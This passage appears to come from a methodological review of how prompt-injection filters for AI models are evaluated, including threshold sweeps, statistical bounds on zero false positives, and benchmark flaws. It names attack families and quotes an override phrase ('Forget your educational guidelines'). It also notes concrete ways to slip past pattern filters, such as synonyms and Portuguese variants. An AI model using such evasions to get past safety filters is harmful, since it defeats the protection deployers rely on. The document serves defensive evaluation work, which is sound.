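| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI (deepset) | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |

Shire and Kim searched the full range of thresholds for their own three filters, looking for an F1 of at least 0.95 with at most 10% false positives on the collected prompts. No threshold in any run met both targets. Among thresholds that met the F1 target, the lowest false-positive rate averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa and 27.7% for DistilBERT, and was 24.1% for the logistic regression.

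They ran this search on the test texts. That would be a mistake if they were choosing a threshold to report, but it makes a negative result more convincing, because the search failed even though it could have benefited from any lucky fit to those texts.

The result covers only these three filters. Shire and Kim instead searched the two released injection filters for the threshold with the best F1 on the validation texts, and found values at opposite ends of the scale. The ProtectAI v2 threshold was 0.002, which raised F1 from 0.904 to 0.929 but raised the false-positive rate on all the hard benign inputs from 21.6% to 32.2%. The DeBERTa-PI threshold was 0.986, which lowered the false-positive rate from 80.4% to 69.4% and barely changed F1. Shire and Kim didn't sweep Prompt Guard 2 because they treated it as a filter without continuous scores, although Maiorano swept its threshold in the tutor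 benchmark.

The result also depends on the required F1. On this test set, an F1 of 0.95 requires catching at least 90.5% of the attacks, even with no false positives. A user who accepts more missed attacks has more options and might prefer a different filter.

### Crossing curves

At a threshold of 0.5, DeBERTa has a higher F1 than DistilBERT and flags fewer of the hard benign inputs (38.3% compared with 47.0%). But when Shire and Kim limited false positives on those inputs to 5%, DistilBERT still caught 78.9% of the attacks, while DeBERTa caught fewer than half. The two models' curves of detection against false positives on hard benign inputs must therefore cross.

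If the two filters' curves cross at a false-positive rate that nobody would accept, one filter is better for every practical purpose. If they cross near the rates that users want, the evaluator should report which filter is better on each side instead of naming a winner. Here, a security course that must let most questions about attacks through would prefer DistilBERT. The 78.9% is a best case, because the threshold was chosen using the labels of the hard benign inputs.

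A second reversal, on the ordinary test set, is doubtful. Shire and Kim report that the area under the curve below 10% false positives is 0.937 for DistilBERT and 0.850 for DeBERTa, where 1 is perfect. They also report that DeBERTa catches 98.4% of attacks at 1% false positives. Its average detection rate between 0% and 10% false positives would then be at least 88.6%, so the 0.850 can't come from the same curve.

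### A cliff in the sweep

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, describe a small filter that runs locally. It converts each prompt into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and a classifier turns these into a score. Its default threshold of 0.25 came from validation results. At that setting, it caught none of 60 DrAttack prompts, which hide a harmful request inside a harmless-looking template. A sweep over lower thresholds gave these results:

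| Threshold | DrAttack prompts caught |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | 100% |
| 0.04 | 75% |
| 0.05 | 58% |
| 0.06 | 33% |
| 0.07 and above | 0% |

A steep drop like this means that many texts have similar scores, so a threshold close to the drop is fragile. If an update to the model lowered these scores by 0.01, a threshold of 0.03 would miss a quarter of the prompts.

Ahmed and colleagues recommend a threshold of 0.03 when such attacks are likely, citing the 60 attack prompts and the scores of 2,000 benign test texts, the highest of which was 0.027. They mention no separate data for choosing this threshold, so they appear to have chosen it using the test data. If so, 100% detection with no false positives shows how well the threshold fits texts they had already seen.

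The published numbers are also inconsistent. If no benign text scores above 0.027, the filter can't have any false positives at 0.25, yet its precision and detection rate at that threshold imply that it flagged more than 100 of the 2,000 benign texts. The paper also says that most DrAttack prompts score between 0.019 and 0.023, which would put them below the threshold reported to catch them all. The stated mean DrAttack score of 0.05 does fit the sweep. Without the individual scores, readers can't tell which figures are right, so the claim of no false positives at 0.03 is unreliable.

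### Matched thresholds chosen on the test data

Goehausen and Sousa acknowledge a similar problem in their comparisons with other filters. For each dataset, they set Gate AI's threshold to match a competitor's published false-positive rate, then calculate F1 on the same texts. They call this double-dipping, citing a 2010 paper by Cawley and Talbot on overfitting in model selection, and say that it slightly overstates the result.

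The choice of threshold can change which filter ranks first. On the 125 texts from BIPIA, Gate AI had an F1 of 80.2% at its common threshold, 7.8 points behind the best competitor. With a threshold matched to a 0% false-positive rate on those texts, its F1 was 91.9%, and it led by 3.9 points. Some of that gain is legitimate, because a matched comparison requires a new threshold. The rest is luck from choosing the threshold on the same texts used for scoring, and the only way to measure it is to choose the threshold on one set of texts and score the filter on another. The reported intervals try to allow for this by resampling the data and choosing the threshold again in some of the resamples. This makes the intervals wider but doesn't remove the bias in the F1 itself.

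They also selected which matched results to show. For competitors other than Lakera Guard, their main table includes one only if the new threshold improved Gate AI's score. A reader who sees only these rows will overestimate how much Gate AI gains from fair matching.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the 1% threshold behind its main results was chosen. According to one passage, it came from separate validation data. According to two others, it came from the predictions on the held-out folds, which are also used to compute the main results. Even if the threshold did come from those predictions, any overfitting is probably small, because a single threshold applies to all 16 datasets and more than 3,000 of the texts are benign.

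### How far can a sweep mislead?

For a single filter with one adjustable threshold, there is a limit to how much a sweep can mislead. Suppose the filter is fixed and the *n* benign test texts are independent samples from its future traffic. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality then states that

chance that the measured false-positive rate is off by more than *ε* at any threshold ≤ 2*e*^(−2*nε*²).

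Setting the right-hand side to 5% gives *ε* = √(ln 40 / 2*n*). With 95% confidence, no threshold in the sweep has a larger error than this:

| Benign test texts | Largest error at any threshold |
|---|---|
| 111 (tutor benchmark) | 12.9 points |
| 872 (collected prompts in PIDS-Bench) | 4.6 points |
| 2,000 (Reflex-Guard) | 3.0 points |
| 18,445 | 1.0 point |

The number of thresholds doesn't appear in the formula. Every threshold uses the same list of scores, and lowering the threshold only adds texts to those already flagged. The same bound therefore covers a sweep over 11 thresholds and a sweep over 1,000.

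The bound is a worst case, and errors at low false-positive rates are usually much smaller. A threshold set just above the highest of 111 benign scores has a true false-positive rate below 2.7% with 95% confidence, even though it was chosen using those scores. In PIDS-Bench, the bound matters for DistilBERT's best run, where the lowest false-positive rate with a high enough F1 was 12.3%. That is within 4.6 points of the 10% limit, so this run might meet the limit on similar prompts. The average of 27.7% is well above the limit.

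Trying many different filters or sets of rules is more dangerous, because each new set can flag different texts. Suppose a developer writes 50 rule sets, each with a true false-positive rate of 2%, and their errors are independent. One rule set flags none of 111 benign texts with probability

0.98^111 = 10.6%.

The chance that at least one of the 50 does so is

1 − (1 − 0.106)^50 = 99.6%.

On average, about five of the 50 will have no false positives, and the developer can choose one and report a rate of zero. On new texts, that one will flag one in 50 harmless questions, just like the others. The table shows how the chance of such a result grows with the number of attempts.

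| Independent rule sets tried | At least one zero, true rate 2% | At least one zero, true rate 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 43% | 1.7% |
| 10 | 67% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 89% | 6.5% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 15.5% |

With 2,000 benign texts instead of 111, a rule set with a true false-positive rate of 2% would have practically no chance of producing zero false positives, even after 50 attempts.

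Successive versions of a real filter share most of their rules, so their errors aren't independent and luck alone produces fewer zeros. But developers look at which harmless texts the filter flagged and change the rules that matched them. A filter with a true rate of 2% flags about two of 111 texts, and two small exceptions can bring that to zero while hardly changing how the filter treats other questions. Both calculations assume the filter was fixed before the test, so neither applies after such edits.

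### A protocol for sweeps

An evaluator can get the benefits of a sweep without overfitting to the test set by separating the data and the decisions:

1. Divide the texts into development, calibration and test sets, and keep all variations of one text in the same set.
2. Write rules, train models and compare versions on the development set only, and record how many versions were tried.
3. Freeze each filter, sweep its threshold on the calibration set and choose a value by a rule stated in advance.
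4. Run every filter on the test set at its frozen threshold, and report this as the main result.
5. Sweep the test scores of all the filters, including the proposed one, and publish the full curves as a check.
6. If the sweep suggests a better threshold, test it on new data before claiming its result.

The first step is easy to get wrong with generated data. Shire and Kim put every paraphrase of a source text in the same set before training. Goehausen and Sousa didn't do this for their main results, but they ran a second cross-validation that kept near-duplicates together to see how much the score depended on them.

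An evaluator with too few texts for separate training, validation and test sets can use nested cross-validation. In each round, they hold out one part of the data for testing and divide the rest into training and validation texts. They choose a threshold on the validation texts and apply it to the held-out part. Goehausen and Sousa used this method to choose the five thresholds between 0.20 and 0.65, so the F1 values for those rounds avoid double-dipping. The evaluator should report the combined results keeping each round's threshold fixed, without searching the combined predictions for a better one.

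The fifth step still requires care in describing what the sweep found. "Filter A is better at every false-positive rate below 5%" describes the whole comparison, so it is hard to produce by choosing one lucky threshold. If a threshold of 0.37 came from the test sweep, then "Filter A catches 92% at a threshold of 0.37" is a selected result.

### What no sweep can repair

A sweep shows how a filter performs on the test texts at every threshold. If those texts don't resemble real traffic, the whole curve can be wrong, even if the evaluator separated the data carefully.

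PIDS-Bench includes a simple filter made of keywords and regular expressions, which Shire and Kim wrote before the test and didn't adjust. On the ordinary test set, it caught only 3.5% of the attacks and flagged none of the 1,848 benign texts, for a precision of 1.0. But it flagged 337 of the 1,472 hard benign inputs, or 22.9%. An evaluator with only the ordinary texts would have concluded that the filter caught too few attacks to be useful but didn't flag benign text.

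Hard benign inputs can also mislead if they all come from one source. Shire and Kim retrained DeBERTa with 419 additional examples similar to the prompts they had written for the test. Its false-positive rate fell from 48.1% to 0.1% on the written prompts, but only from 31.4% to 31.0% on the collected prompts. Varying the number of added examples between 100 and 419 made no consistent difference. A sweep on the written prompts alone would have suggested that the problem was solved. Results also varied among the collected prompts: DeBERTa flagged 37.0% of those from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chats, and only 4.7% of those from Dolly, a set of instructions written by people.

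Changing the subject or format had similarly uneven effects. At a threshold of 0.5, DistilBERT caught at least 99% of attacks phrased for medicine, law or finance, but only 43.5% of those phrased for programming. The logistic regression flagged 25.2% of harmless legal texts, but at most 1.2% of those in each of the other three subjects. When Shire and Kim put an official-looking instruction in front of hard benign inputs, DeBERTa flagged 91.8% of them.

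Reflex-Guard's 2,000 benign test texts all come from AlpacaEval, a set of general requests that also supplied the benign training texts. Ahmed and colleagues suggest using the 0.03 threshold only for prompts with phrases such as "for educational purposes", which are typical of DrAttack. Students and researchers use the same phrases in harmless questions, and the AlpacaEval scores are weak evidence of how many of those the filter would block. Estimating that would require measuring the false-positive rate separately on harmless prompts with these phrases.

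Generating more test data by the same method doesn't fully solve the problem either. Maiorano regenerated the tutor benchmark with ten random seeds and found the same ranking of defenses each time. This makes it less likely that the ranking came from one lucky set of queries, but every set drew on the same bank of questions.

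## What do zero false positives in a test of n benign inputs prove?

A filter that wrongly blocks 1% of benign queries will still produce no false positives in a test of 111 such queries about a third of the time. Maiorano's pipeline had no false positives on 111 benign queries, so its true false-positive rate could still be 1%. A test with no false positives can only rule out rates above some limit, and that limit falls as the number of benign inputs grows.

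### The exact bound and the rule of three

Suppose a filter has a true false-positive rate *F* and the test has *n* independent benign inputs. Each input passes with probability 1 − *F*, so

chance of no false positives = (1 − *F*)^*n*.

For 111 inputs, the chances are:

| True false-positive rate | Chance of zero false positives in 111 |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89% |
| 0.5% | 57% |
| 1% | 33% |
| 2% | 11% |
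| 3% | 3.4% |
| 5% | 0.3% |

By convention, a 95% bound excludes the rates that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *F*)^*n* to 0.05 and solving for *F* gives

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

With *n* = 111, the bound is 2.7%. The same formula applies to a threshold set just above every calibration score, because both bounds depend on the chance that *n* benign texts in a row cause no alarm.

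When *n* is large, the bound is roughly 3/*n*, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so 0.05^(1/*n*) is about *e*^(−3/*n*), which is close to 1 − 3/*n*. For 111 inputs, the rule gives 2.70%, compared with an exact 2.66%. For ten inputs, it gives 30% instead of 25.9%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons for samples of more than 30 patients.

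Clopper and Pearson published the exact method, which works for any count, in 1934. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the rule of three to doctors in a 1983 article, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) retell an example from that article in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*. A contrast agent used in radiology caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent caused none in its first 167. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 1.8%, or 12 times the old agent's risk. If the new agent were as risky as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients.

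The next table shows the exact bound for three tests of safety filters and for two targets. The 339 and 1,533 inputs are harmless tool outputs from Liu's study, and some filters flagged none of them.

| Benign inputs, none flagged | Upper bound | Harmless requests blocked per 100,000 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 111 (tutor benchmark) | 2.7% | 2,663 |
| 339 (AgentDojo) | 0.88% | 880 |
| 1,533 (τ-bench) | 0.20% | 195 |
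| 2,995 (to claim less than 0.1%) | 0.10% | 100 |
| 29,956 (to claim less than 0.01%) | 0.01% | 10 |

A tutor whose filter had no false positives in a test of 111 harmless questions could still block almost 2,700 of the next 100,000 without contradicting that result. To support a claim that the false-positive rate is ten times lower, a test needs about ten times as many benign inputs.

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues, 2026) derives the figure of 2,995 for detectors of AI-written text and lists the bound's requirements. The evaluator must fix the filter and the test size before seeing any results, and the test inputs must be independent of each other and of the data used to build the filter. An evaluator who watches the results to decide when to stop needs a sequential method instead. The bound applies to Prompt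 Guard 2's zero false positives at a threshold of 0.05, and at any other threshold above the highest benign score, but it applies to the pipeline only if Maiorano stopped editing the rules before the test.

The bound is weaker for smaller groups within the test. Maiorano labelled each query with one of five simulated users, such as a curious beginner or a teaching assistant. The pipeline had no false positives for any of them, which Maiorano takes as a sign that harmless questions are safe from blocking whoever asks them. But the published percentages imply only 20 to 26 benign queries per user, so the upper bounds on the false-positive rates range from 11% to 14%. Even if the pipeline blocked one in ten of the beginner's harmless questions, a test of this size would quite often show no false positives.

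### One-sided, two-sided and Bayesian answers

Different methods give somewhat different upper limits for the same result of 0 in 111:

| Method | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Exact, one-sided 95% | 2.7% |
| Exact, two-sided 95% | 3.3% |
| Wilson, two-sided 95% | 3.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior, 95th percentile | 2.6% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior, 95th percentile | 1.7% |

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or roughly 3.7/*n*. When the false-positive count is zero, the lower limit is also zero and only the upper limit is uncertain, so the one-sided bound is the natural choice. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) also uses a one-sided bound when a sample of a model's answers contains no harmful ones. Either limit is acceptable if a paper states which one it reports.

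The 95% in both limits describes the method's reliability. If many evaluators tested filters this way, at least 95% of their limits would be at or above the true rates. This doesn't mean that a particular filter's true rate has a 95% probability of being below its limit. Calculating that probability requires a prior, which describes how likely each false-positive rate seemed before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the 95th percentile for the true rate after a test with no false positives is 1 − 0.05^(1/(*n* + 1)), almost the same as the exact bound.

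Other priors give quite different limits. The Jeffreys prior, another common choice when claiming no prior knowledge, puts more weight on rates near 0% and 100%, and lowers the limit from 2.6% to 1.7%. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no prior is neutral when the count is zero, and they recommend basing the prior on existing knowledge. In the contrast-agent example, their prior centred on the old agent's risk lowered the upper limit from 1.8% to 0.11%. They also object that a uniform prior gives even odds that the rate is above 50%, which is absurd for a rare drug reaction. It is less absurd for safety filters, since two of the fifteen that Liu tested flagged more than half of τ-bench's harmless outputs. An evaluator who uses an optimistic prior for their own filter should at least report the exact bound as well.

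Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared such methods on simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the familiar interval

rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / *n*).

With 100 questions, these nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it even less often. When the observed rate is zero, the estimated standard error is also zero, so the interval shrinks to a single point. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior, and consider the exact interval generally too wide.

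For a count of zero, however, the exact and Wilson intervals are nearly identical, so the exact one has little disadvantage. *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) notes that some regulators require exact intervals because their coverage never falls below the stated level. Bowyer and colleagues' sample code for the Bayesian interval cuts 2.5% of the probability from each end, so for 0 in 111 it gives 0.02% to 3.2%, which excludes the observed rate of zero.

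The choice matters more when someone uses the false-positive rate in another calculation. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn who was the first to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one child in 250,000. The child would certainly have the disorder if the test's false-positive rate were exactly zero, but Smith, Winkler and Fryback calculate in *The First Positive* (2000) that the chance would be only 4.9% if the rate were one in 13,000.

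The same problem arises with the tutor's filter. The pipeline detects 53.7% of attacks. If one query in 1,000 is an attack, every alarm is real at a false-positive rate of zero, but only about 2% of alarms are real at a rate of 2.7%. A teacher who wanted to discipline students based on an alarm would need a much larger test first.

### Why the bootstrap fails at zero

Many evaluations calculate error bars with the bootstrap. The evaluator draws *n* results at random from the *n* observed ones, with repeats allowed, and calculates the false-positive rate. After thousands of such draws, the middle 95% of the rates form the interval. The method treats the observed results as a stand-in for all future ones. If none of the 111 observed results is a false positive, no resample can contain one. Every rate is then zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, however small the test was.

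Maiorano used 3,000 such resamples. In its balanced setting, NeMo Guardrails missed none of the 369 attacks, and the paper gives a 95% interval of 0.00% to 0.00% for its miss rate. The exact one-sided upper bound is 0.8%, or about 800 missed attacks in 100,000. A school relying on the printed interval would think the benchmark had proved that the filter misses no attacks.

The same table also labels the pipeline's false-positive range, 0.00% to 2.70%, as a bootstrap interval. Resampling 111 zeros can't produce that upper limit. It equals 3/111, so Maiorano probably replaced the bootstrap result with the rule of three for false positives but kept the bootstrap result for missed attacks. Elsewhere, Maiorano correctly reports an exact one-sided bound of 2.67% for the pipeline. The table also applies the 2.70% limit to the baseline with no defence, which can't have a false positive because it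 never blocks anything.

The bootstrap is also unreliable when the count is just above zero. With one false positive in 111, it would give an interval of 0% to 2.7%, while the exact two-sided interval extends to 4.9%. For Prompt Guard 2's four false positives, Maiorano's bootstrap interval ends at 7.2% and the exact interval ends at 9.0%. Evaluators can avoid this by using the exact formula for every count, which takes one line of code in standard statistics software.

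### Zero against four

At its calibrated threshold of 0.031, Prompt Guard 2 flagged four of the same 111 harmless questions (3.6%). Maiorano presents the pipeline's zero false positives as an advantage, but a difference of four questions could easily be due to chance.

Because both filters screened the same questions, the right comparison is paired. McNemar's test ignores the questions on which the two filters agree and looks only at those that one flagged and the other passed. If the filters were equally prone to false alarms, each such question would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Here there are four, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged all of them. The chance that four tosses all land on the same side is

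*p* = 2 × 0.5^4 = 0.125.

The usual requirement is a *p*-value below 0.05. A result of 0 false positives against 5 would give 0.0625 and fall short, while 0 against 6 would give 0.031 and pass. If the pipeline's true false-positive rate were zero and Prompt Guard 2's were 3.6%, a test would need about 220 benign questions, twice as many as the benchmark had, for an 80% chance of passing.

The test usually requires each filter's result on every question, which papers rarely publish. When one filter has no false positives, the totals are enough, because every question the other filter flagged is a disagreement. NeMo flagged 18 harmless questions at its balanced setting and the pipeline flagged none, so the same calculation shows a clear difference, with a *p*-value of about 0.000008.

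Maiorano applied the exact McNemar test to attacks and found that the full pipeline blocks significantly more than its first layer alone, with a *p*-value below 10^−25. This is less impressive than it looks because the pipeline includes the first layer and so blocks everything that layer blocks. All 86 attacks on which they differed therefore had to favor the pipeline. The more interesting comparison, between the pipeline's false positives and Prompt Guard 2's, gives a *p*-value of 0.125.

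The data are consistent with a large advantage for the pipeline and with no advantage, so a *p*-value of 0.125 doesn't show that the two filters are equally good. The exact confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 1.0% to 9.0% for Prompt Guard 2 and from 0% to 3.3% for the pipeline.

### Inputs that are not independent

All these calculations count each benign input as a separate trial, but several rewordings of one question add little information to a test set, just as they add little to a calibration set.

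Rewordings add especially little for filters built from fixed patterns, because a pattern tends to match all versions of a phrase or none. In an extreme case, Maiorano's pipeline caught every English attack that tried to give the tutor a new role and missed every Portuguese one. More Portuguese versions of these attacks would have raised the number of misses without revealing anything new. The benign queries came from the same kind of question bank, which combined simulated users with scenarios, and Maiorano doesn't state how many distinct questions it held.

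Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect. If a test has *m* inputs from each source and *ρ* is the correlation between results from the same source, then

effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*).

The effective number of inputs falls from *n* when *ρ* = 0 to the number of sources when *ρ* = 1. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) reports *ρ* for two benchmarks. One is GSM-Symbolic, which contains many versions of each school mathematics problem. The correlation between versions was about 0.74. Scores on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 when they came from ten. Intervals calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with ten.

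The other benchmark consists of programming tasks from 12 software projects, and tasks from the same project had a correlation of only about 0.04. Sharing a topic seems to matter much less than sharing a template. The next table applies both correlations to a clean test of 111 benign questions.

| Versions of each question | Upper bound, *ρ* = 0.04 | Upper bound, *ρ* = 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | 2.7% |
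| 3 | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 3.1% | 10.1% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 18.7% |

These figures are rough because they were calculated by putting an effective sample size into a formula meant for real counts. The correlations also come from tests of problem-solving, and false alarms may be correlated differently. Still, the figures show that a generated test set with ten versions of each question could leave the false-positive rate almost unknown.

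A test with no false positives can't be used to estimate *ρ*, because every source has the same result. Qiu found a similar limit in tests with few sources. When all the tasks came from one project, resampling whole projects, a common way to account for dependence, produced intervals that never contained the true score. Qiu instead estimated the correlation from other systems' results on the same benchmark. An evaluator of filters could, for example, use NeMo's 18 false positives in the tutor benchmark to check whether versions of one question tend to be flagged together, though the pipeline might behave differently.

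A more cautious method counts sources instead of inputs. Liu's 339 tool outputs came from 97 AgentDojo tasks, about 3.5 per task. Horizon-Labs (a filter trained on agent data) and the smaller Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of them. If the outputs are independent, the upper bound on the false-positive rate is 0.9%. Counted by task, with 0 of 97 flagged, it is 3.0%. The per-task bound is also more useful to someone running an agent, because it is an upper bound on the share of tasks that false alarms would stop. On τ-bench, where the 1,533 outputs came from 675 tasks, counting by task raises the bound from 0.20% to 0.44%.

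The effective sample size for individual outputs probably lies between the two counts, and it depends on the filter. If errors were independent, ProtectAI v2, with a false-positive rate of 30.1% per output, would have stopped roughly 71% of the AgentDojo tasks, and it actually stopped 69.1%. The first Prompt Guard, at 31.9% per output, would have stopped about 74% but stopped only 53.6%, so its false alarms were concentrated in certain tasks. If a filter has no false alarms, we can't check whether they cluster this way, so the bound based on the number of tasks is safer to report.

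Even tasks may not be fully independent. AgentDojo's 97 tasks belong to four simulated settings, such as a bank and a travel service, and tasks in the same setting use the same invented records. Counting each setting as one trial would give a bound of 53%, which is too pessimistic to be useful. The evaluator has to judge which inputs are different enough to count separately, and should state the number of sources next to the number of inputs.

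### Future inputs

The bound applies to inputs from the same source as the test. Mandap and colleagues show that if future inputs come from a different source, the false-positive rate can rise by at most *δ*, the total variation distance between the two sources. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of any set of texts under the two sources. Suppose 5% of a tutor's future questions are of a kind that the test didn't include, and the rest are like the tested ones. Then *δ* is 5 percentage points, and the upper bound for 0 in 111 rises from 2.7% to 7.7%.

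In practice, nobody knows *δ*, and Mandap and colleagues warn that a small sample of real traffic isn't enough to establish it. Maiorano had no such sample because the tutor had not yet launched. A larger test from the same source doesn't reduce the uncertainty about *δ*. For the keyword filter in PIDS-Bench, zero false positives on 1,848 ordinary texts give an upper bound of 0.16%, but its false-positive rate on the hard benign inputs was 22.9%.

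## When does a zero come from cautious design, and when from the test?

A filter may flag no benign inputs because its design makes false alarms rare, or because the test was unlikely to trigger one. The statistical bounds can't distinguish these cases because they assume that the test inputs are typical and that the evaluator counted every decision correctly. If the zero comes from the design, false alarms should stay rare on new texts, though the filter usually misses some attacks as a result. A zero that comes from the test is weak evidence about new texts.

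### Designs that rarely raise false alarms

A rule that requires several conditions at once rarely matches harmless text. One pattern in Maiorano's tutor pipeline flags a query only if it contains "give", "full" and "solution" in that order, so "give me a hint" passes. Suppose 10% of harmless questions contain "give", 3% contain "full" and 8% contain "solution". If the words appeared independently, 0.024% of harmless questions would contain all three. A sixth of those, or one harmless question in 25,000, would have them in the right order.

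But words in a sentence aren't independent. If "solution" follows in half the questions that contain "full", and "give" comes earlier in 10% of those, the pattern flags about one harmless question in 670. False positives also add up across patterns. If 30 patterns each flag different questions, keeping their combined false-positive rate below 1% means that the average pattern must flag fewer than one harmless question in 3,000.

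The same multiplication lowers the detection rate. If 70% of attacks contain "give", 50% "full" and 60% "solution", and the words occur independently, only 21% of attacks contain all three. An attacker can avoid the pattern by writing "complete" instead of "full". One of Maiorano's sample attacks begins "Forget your educational guidelines", and none of the patterns printed in the paper matches it. The closest pattern requires "forget" followed by "rules" or "instructions".

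Structural checks can also keep false alarms low. The pipeline puts a student's code between two markers and blocks input that would close them early. Students will rarely type such a marker by accident. But an attacker who just asks for the answer doesn't need the markers, so this check misses the attack.

A high threshold also makes a filter miss more attacks. In Maiorano's sweep, Prompt Guard 2 flagged no harmless questions at any threshold from 0.05 to 0.99, but its misses rose from 150 to 241 of the 369 attacks as the threshold increased. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* tests DonkeyRail, a filter that flags an AI agent's reply if it copies too much of the text the agent retrieved, because copying can pass an attacker's instruction on to other agents. At a threshold of 0.99998, DonkeyRail flagged none of the 192 legitimate replies, but it also missed all 13 replies that passed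 on an instruction.

In the tutor pipeline, the cost depends heavily on the type of attack and on the language:

| Attack family | English attacks missed | Portuguese attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| New role for the tutor | 0% | 100% |
| Cancelled instructions | 0% | 55.6% |
| Request hidden in an output format | 0% | 43.3% |
| Escalation over several turns | 52.0% | 100% |
| Extraction of hidden instructions | 52.9% | 100% |
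| Encoded request | 60.0% | 41.7% |
| All | 25.1% | 73.5% |

These percentages are 52 of 207 English attacks and 119 of 162 Portuguese ones. Maiorano found that 34% of the Portuguese attack patterns had no matching rule. Some of the missed attacks used an unexpected accent, such as "ignorár", and others were translated literally from English and no longer fitted the patterns.

### Tests that produce a zero

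A zero may come from benign inputs that are too easy. If no harmless text in the test mentions instructions or attacks, a filter that flags every such mention will pass, as the keyword filter in PIDS-Bench did on ordinary texts. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) warns that detectors tested only on attacks and ordinary text may appear strong while blocking realistic harmless prompts.

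Test inputs can also be too easy because of the kind of text they contain. Liu found that ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of emails, but 30.1% and 66.9% of the harmless tool outputs in two agent benchmarks. Someone who tested that filter on 50 web pages would have a 78% chance of seeing no false positives.

A developer can also edit the rules until the filter flags nothing in the benign set, which guarantees a false-positive count of zero on that set, or try enough rule sets that one reaches zero by chance.

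If a filter outputs scores, an evaluator can set the threshold just above the highest benign score in the test. This gives zero false positives even if the scores are random. With 111 benign texts, a filter with random scores would catch one attack in 112 on average.

A test can also produce a zero if someone relabels or drops the texts that the filter flagged. Suppose a filter flags three of 111 benign texts, and a reviewer removes all three because they look suspicious. The result becomes 0 of 108. The reviewer may be right about each text, but reviewing only the flagged texts can lower the false-positive count but cannot raise it.

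*The Mirror Design Pattern* (2026) describes a similar review of attack samples. Two detectors caught only about 21% of one group of supposed injections. Inspection showed that the group contained direct requests for harmful content, such as bomb-making instructions, rather than injections, so the paper stopped treating the result as a test of injection detection. The paper disclosed this correction, which was sound. But a poor result is more likely than a good one to prompt such an inspection, so reviewers should check labels without knowing the filter's decisions.

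Software failures can have the same effect. If a filter times out, or reads only the first part of a document, many systems let the text through and record it as allowed. When a share *u* of benign inputs gets no verdict and the failures are unrelated to the text, the measured false-positive rate is (1 − *u*) times the true rate. In practice, the distortion may be larger, because long documents are the most likely to time out and have the most chances to trigger a false alarm.

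Rounding can hide false positives only in large tests. Four false positives in 10,000 inputs is a rate of 0.04%, which appears as 0.0% in a table with one decimal place. In the tutor benchmark, a single false positive would give a rate of 0.9%, so rounding can't explain its zero.

### Filters that never fire

A filter that flags nothing has no false positives. In Maiorano's results, the tutor with no defence misses every attack but receives a user-experience rating of "Excellent", the same as the pipeline.

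Such a filter can also have high accuracy. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents* uses LLMail-Inject, a public collection of attacks on an email assistant. Only 0.8% of the submissions in its first phase fully succeeded, so a classifier that never predicted success would classify 99.2% of them correctly.

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found released detectors that behaved this way. It tested nine detectors on four tasks, using 100 long generated documents per task. The attacks impersonated someone in authority, such as a conference chair who orders the AI reviewer to give a paper a high rating. Each cell below gives the share of harmless documents flagged, then the share of attacks missed.

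| Detector | Paper review | Résumé screening | Email summary | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (Protect AI) | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| EVD | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| PIShield | 0% / 34% | 0% / 45% | 0% / 85% | 0% / 13% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 4% / 62% | 0% / 42% | 1% / 98% | 0% / 37% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 75% / 0% | 41% / 0% | 95% / 0% | 73% / 5% |
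| DistilBERT | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% |

DeBERTa, EVD (which classifies a numerical representation of the text) and PIShield flagged none of the 400 harmless documents. If the documents are independent, the upper bound on each filter's false-positive rate is 0.7%. The bound is equally valid for all three, but only PIShield separated some attacks from harmless documents. DeBERTa and EVD flagged no attacks, and PIShield missed 13% to 85% of them, depending on the task. On a second set of real documents, DeBERTa and EVD again flagged nothing, and PIShield missed 18% to 74% of the attacks with no false positives. On the generated documents, DistilBERT missed no attacks because it flagged everything.

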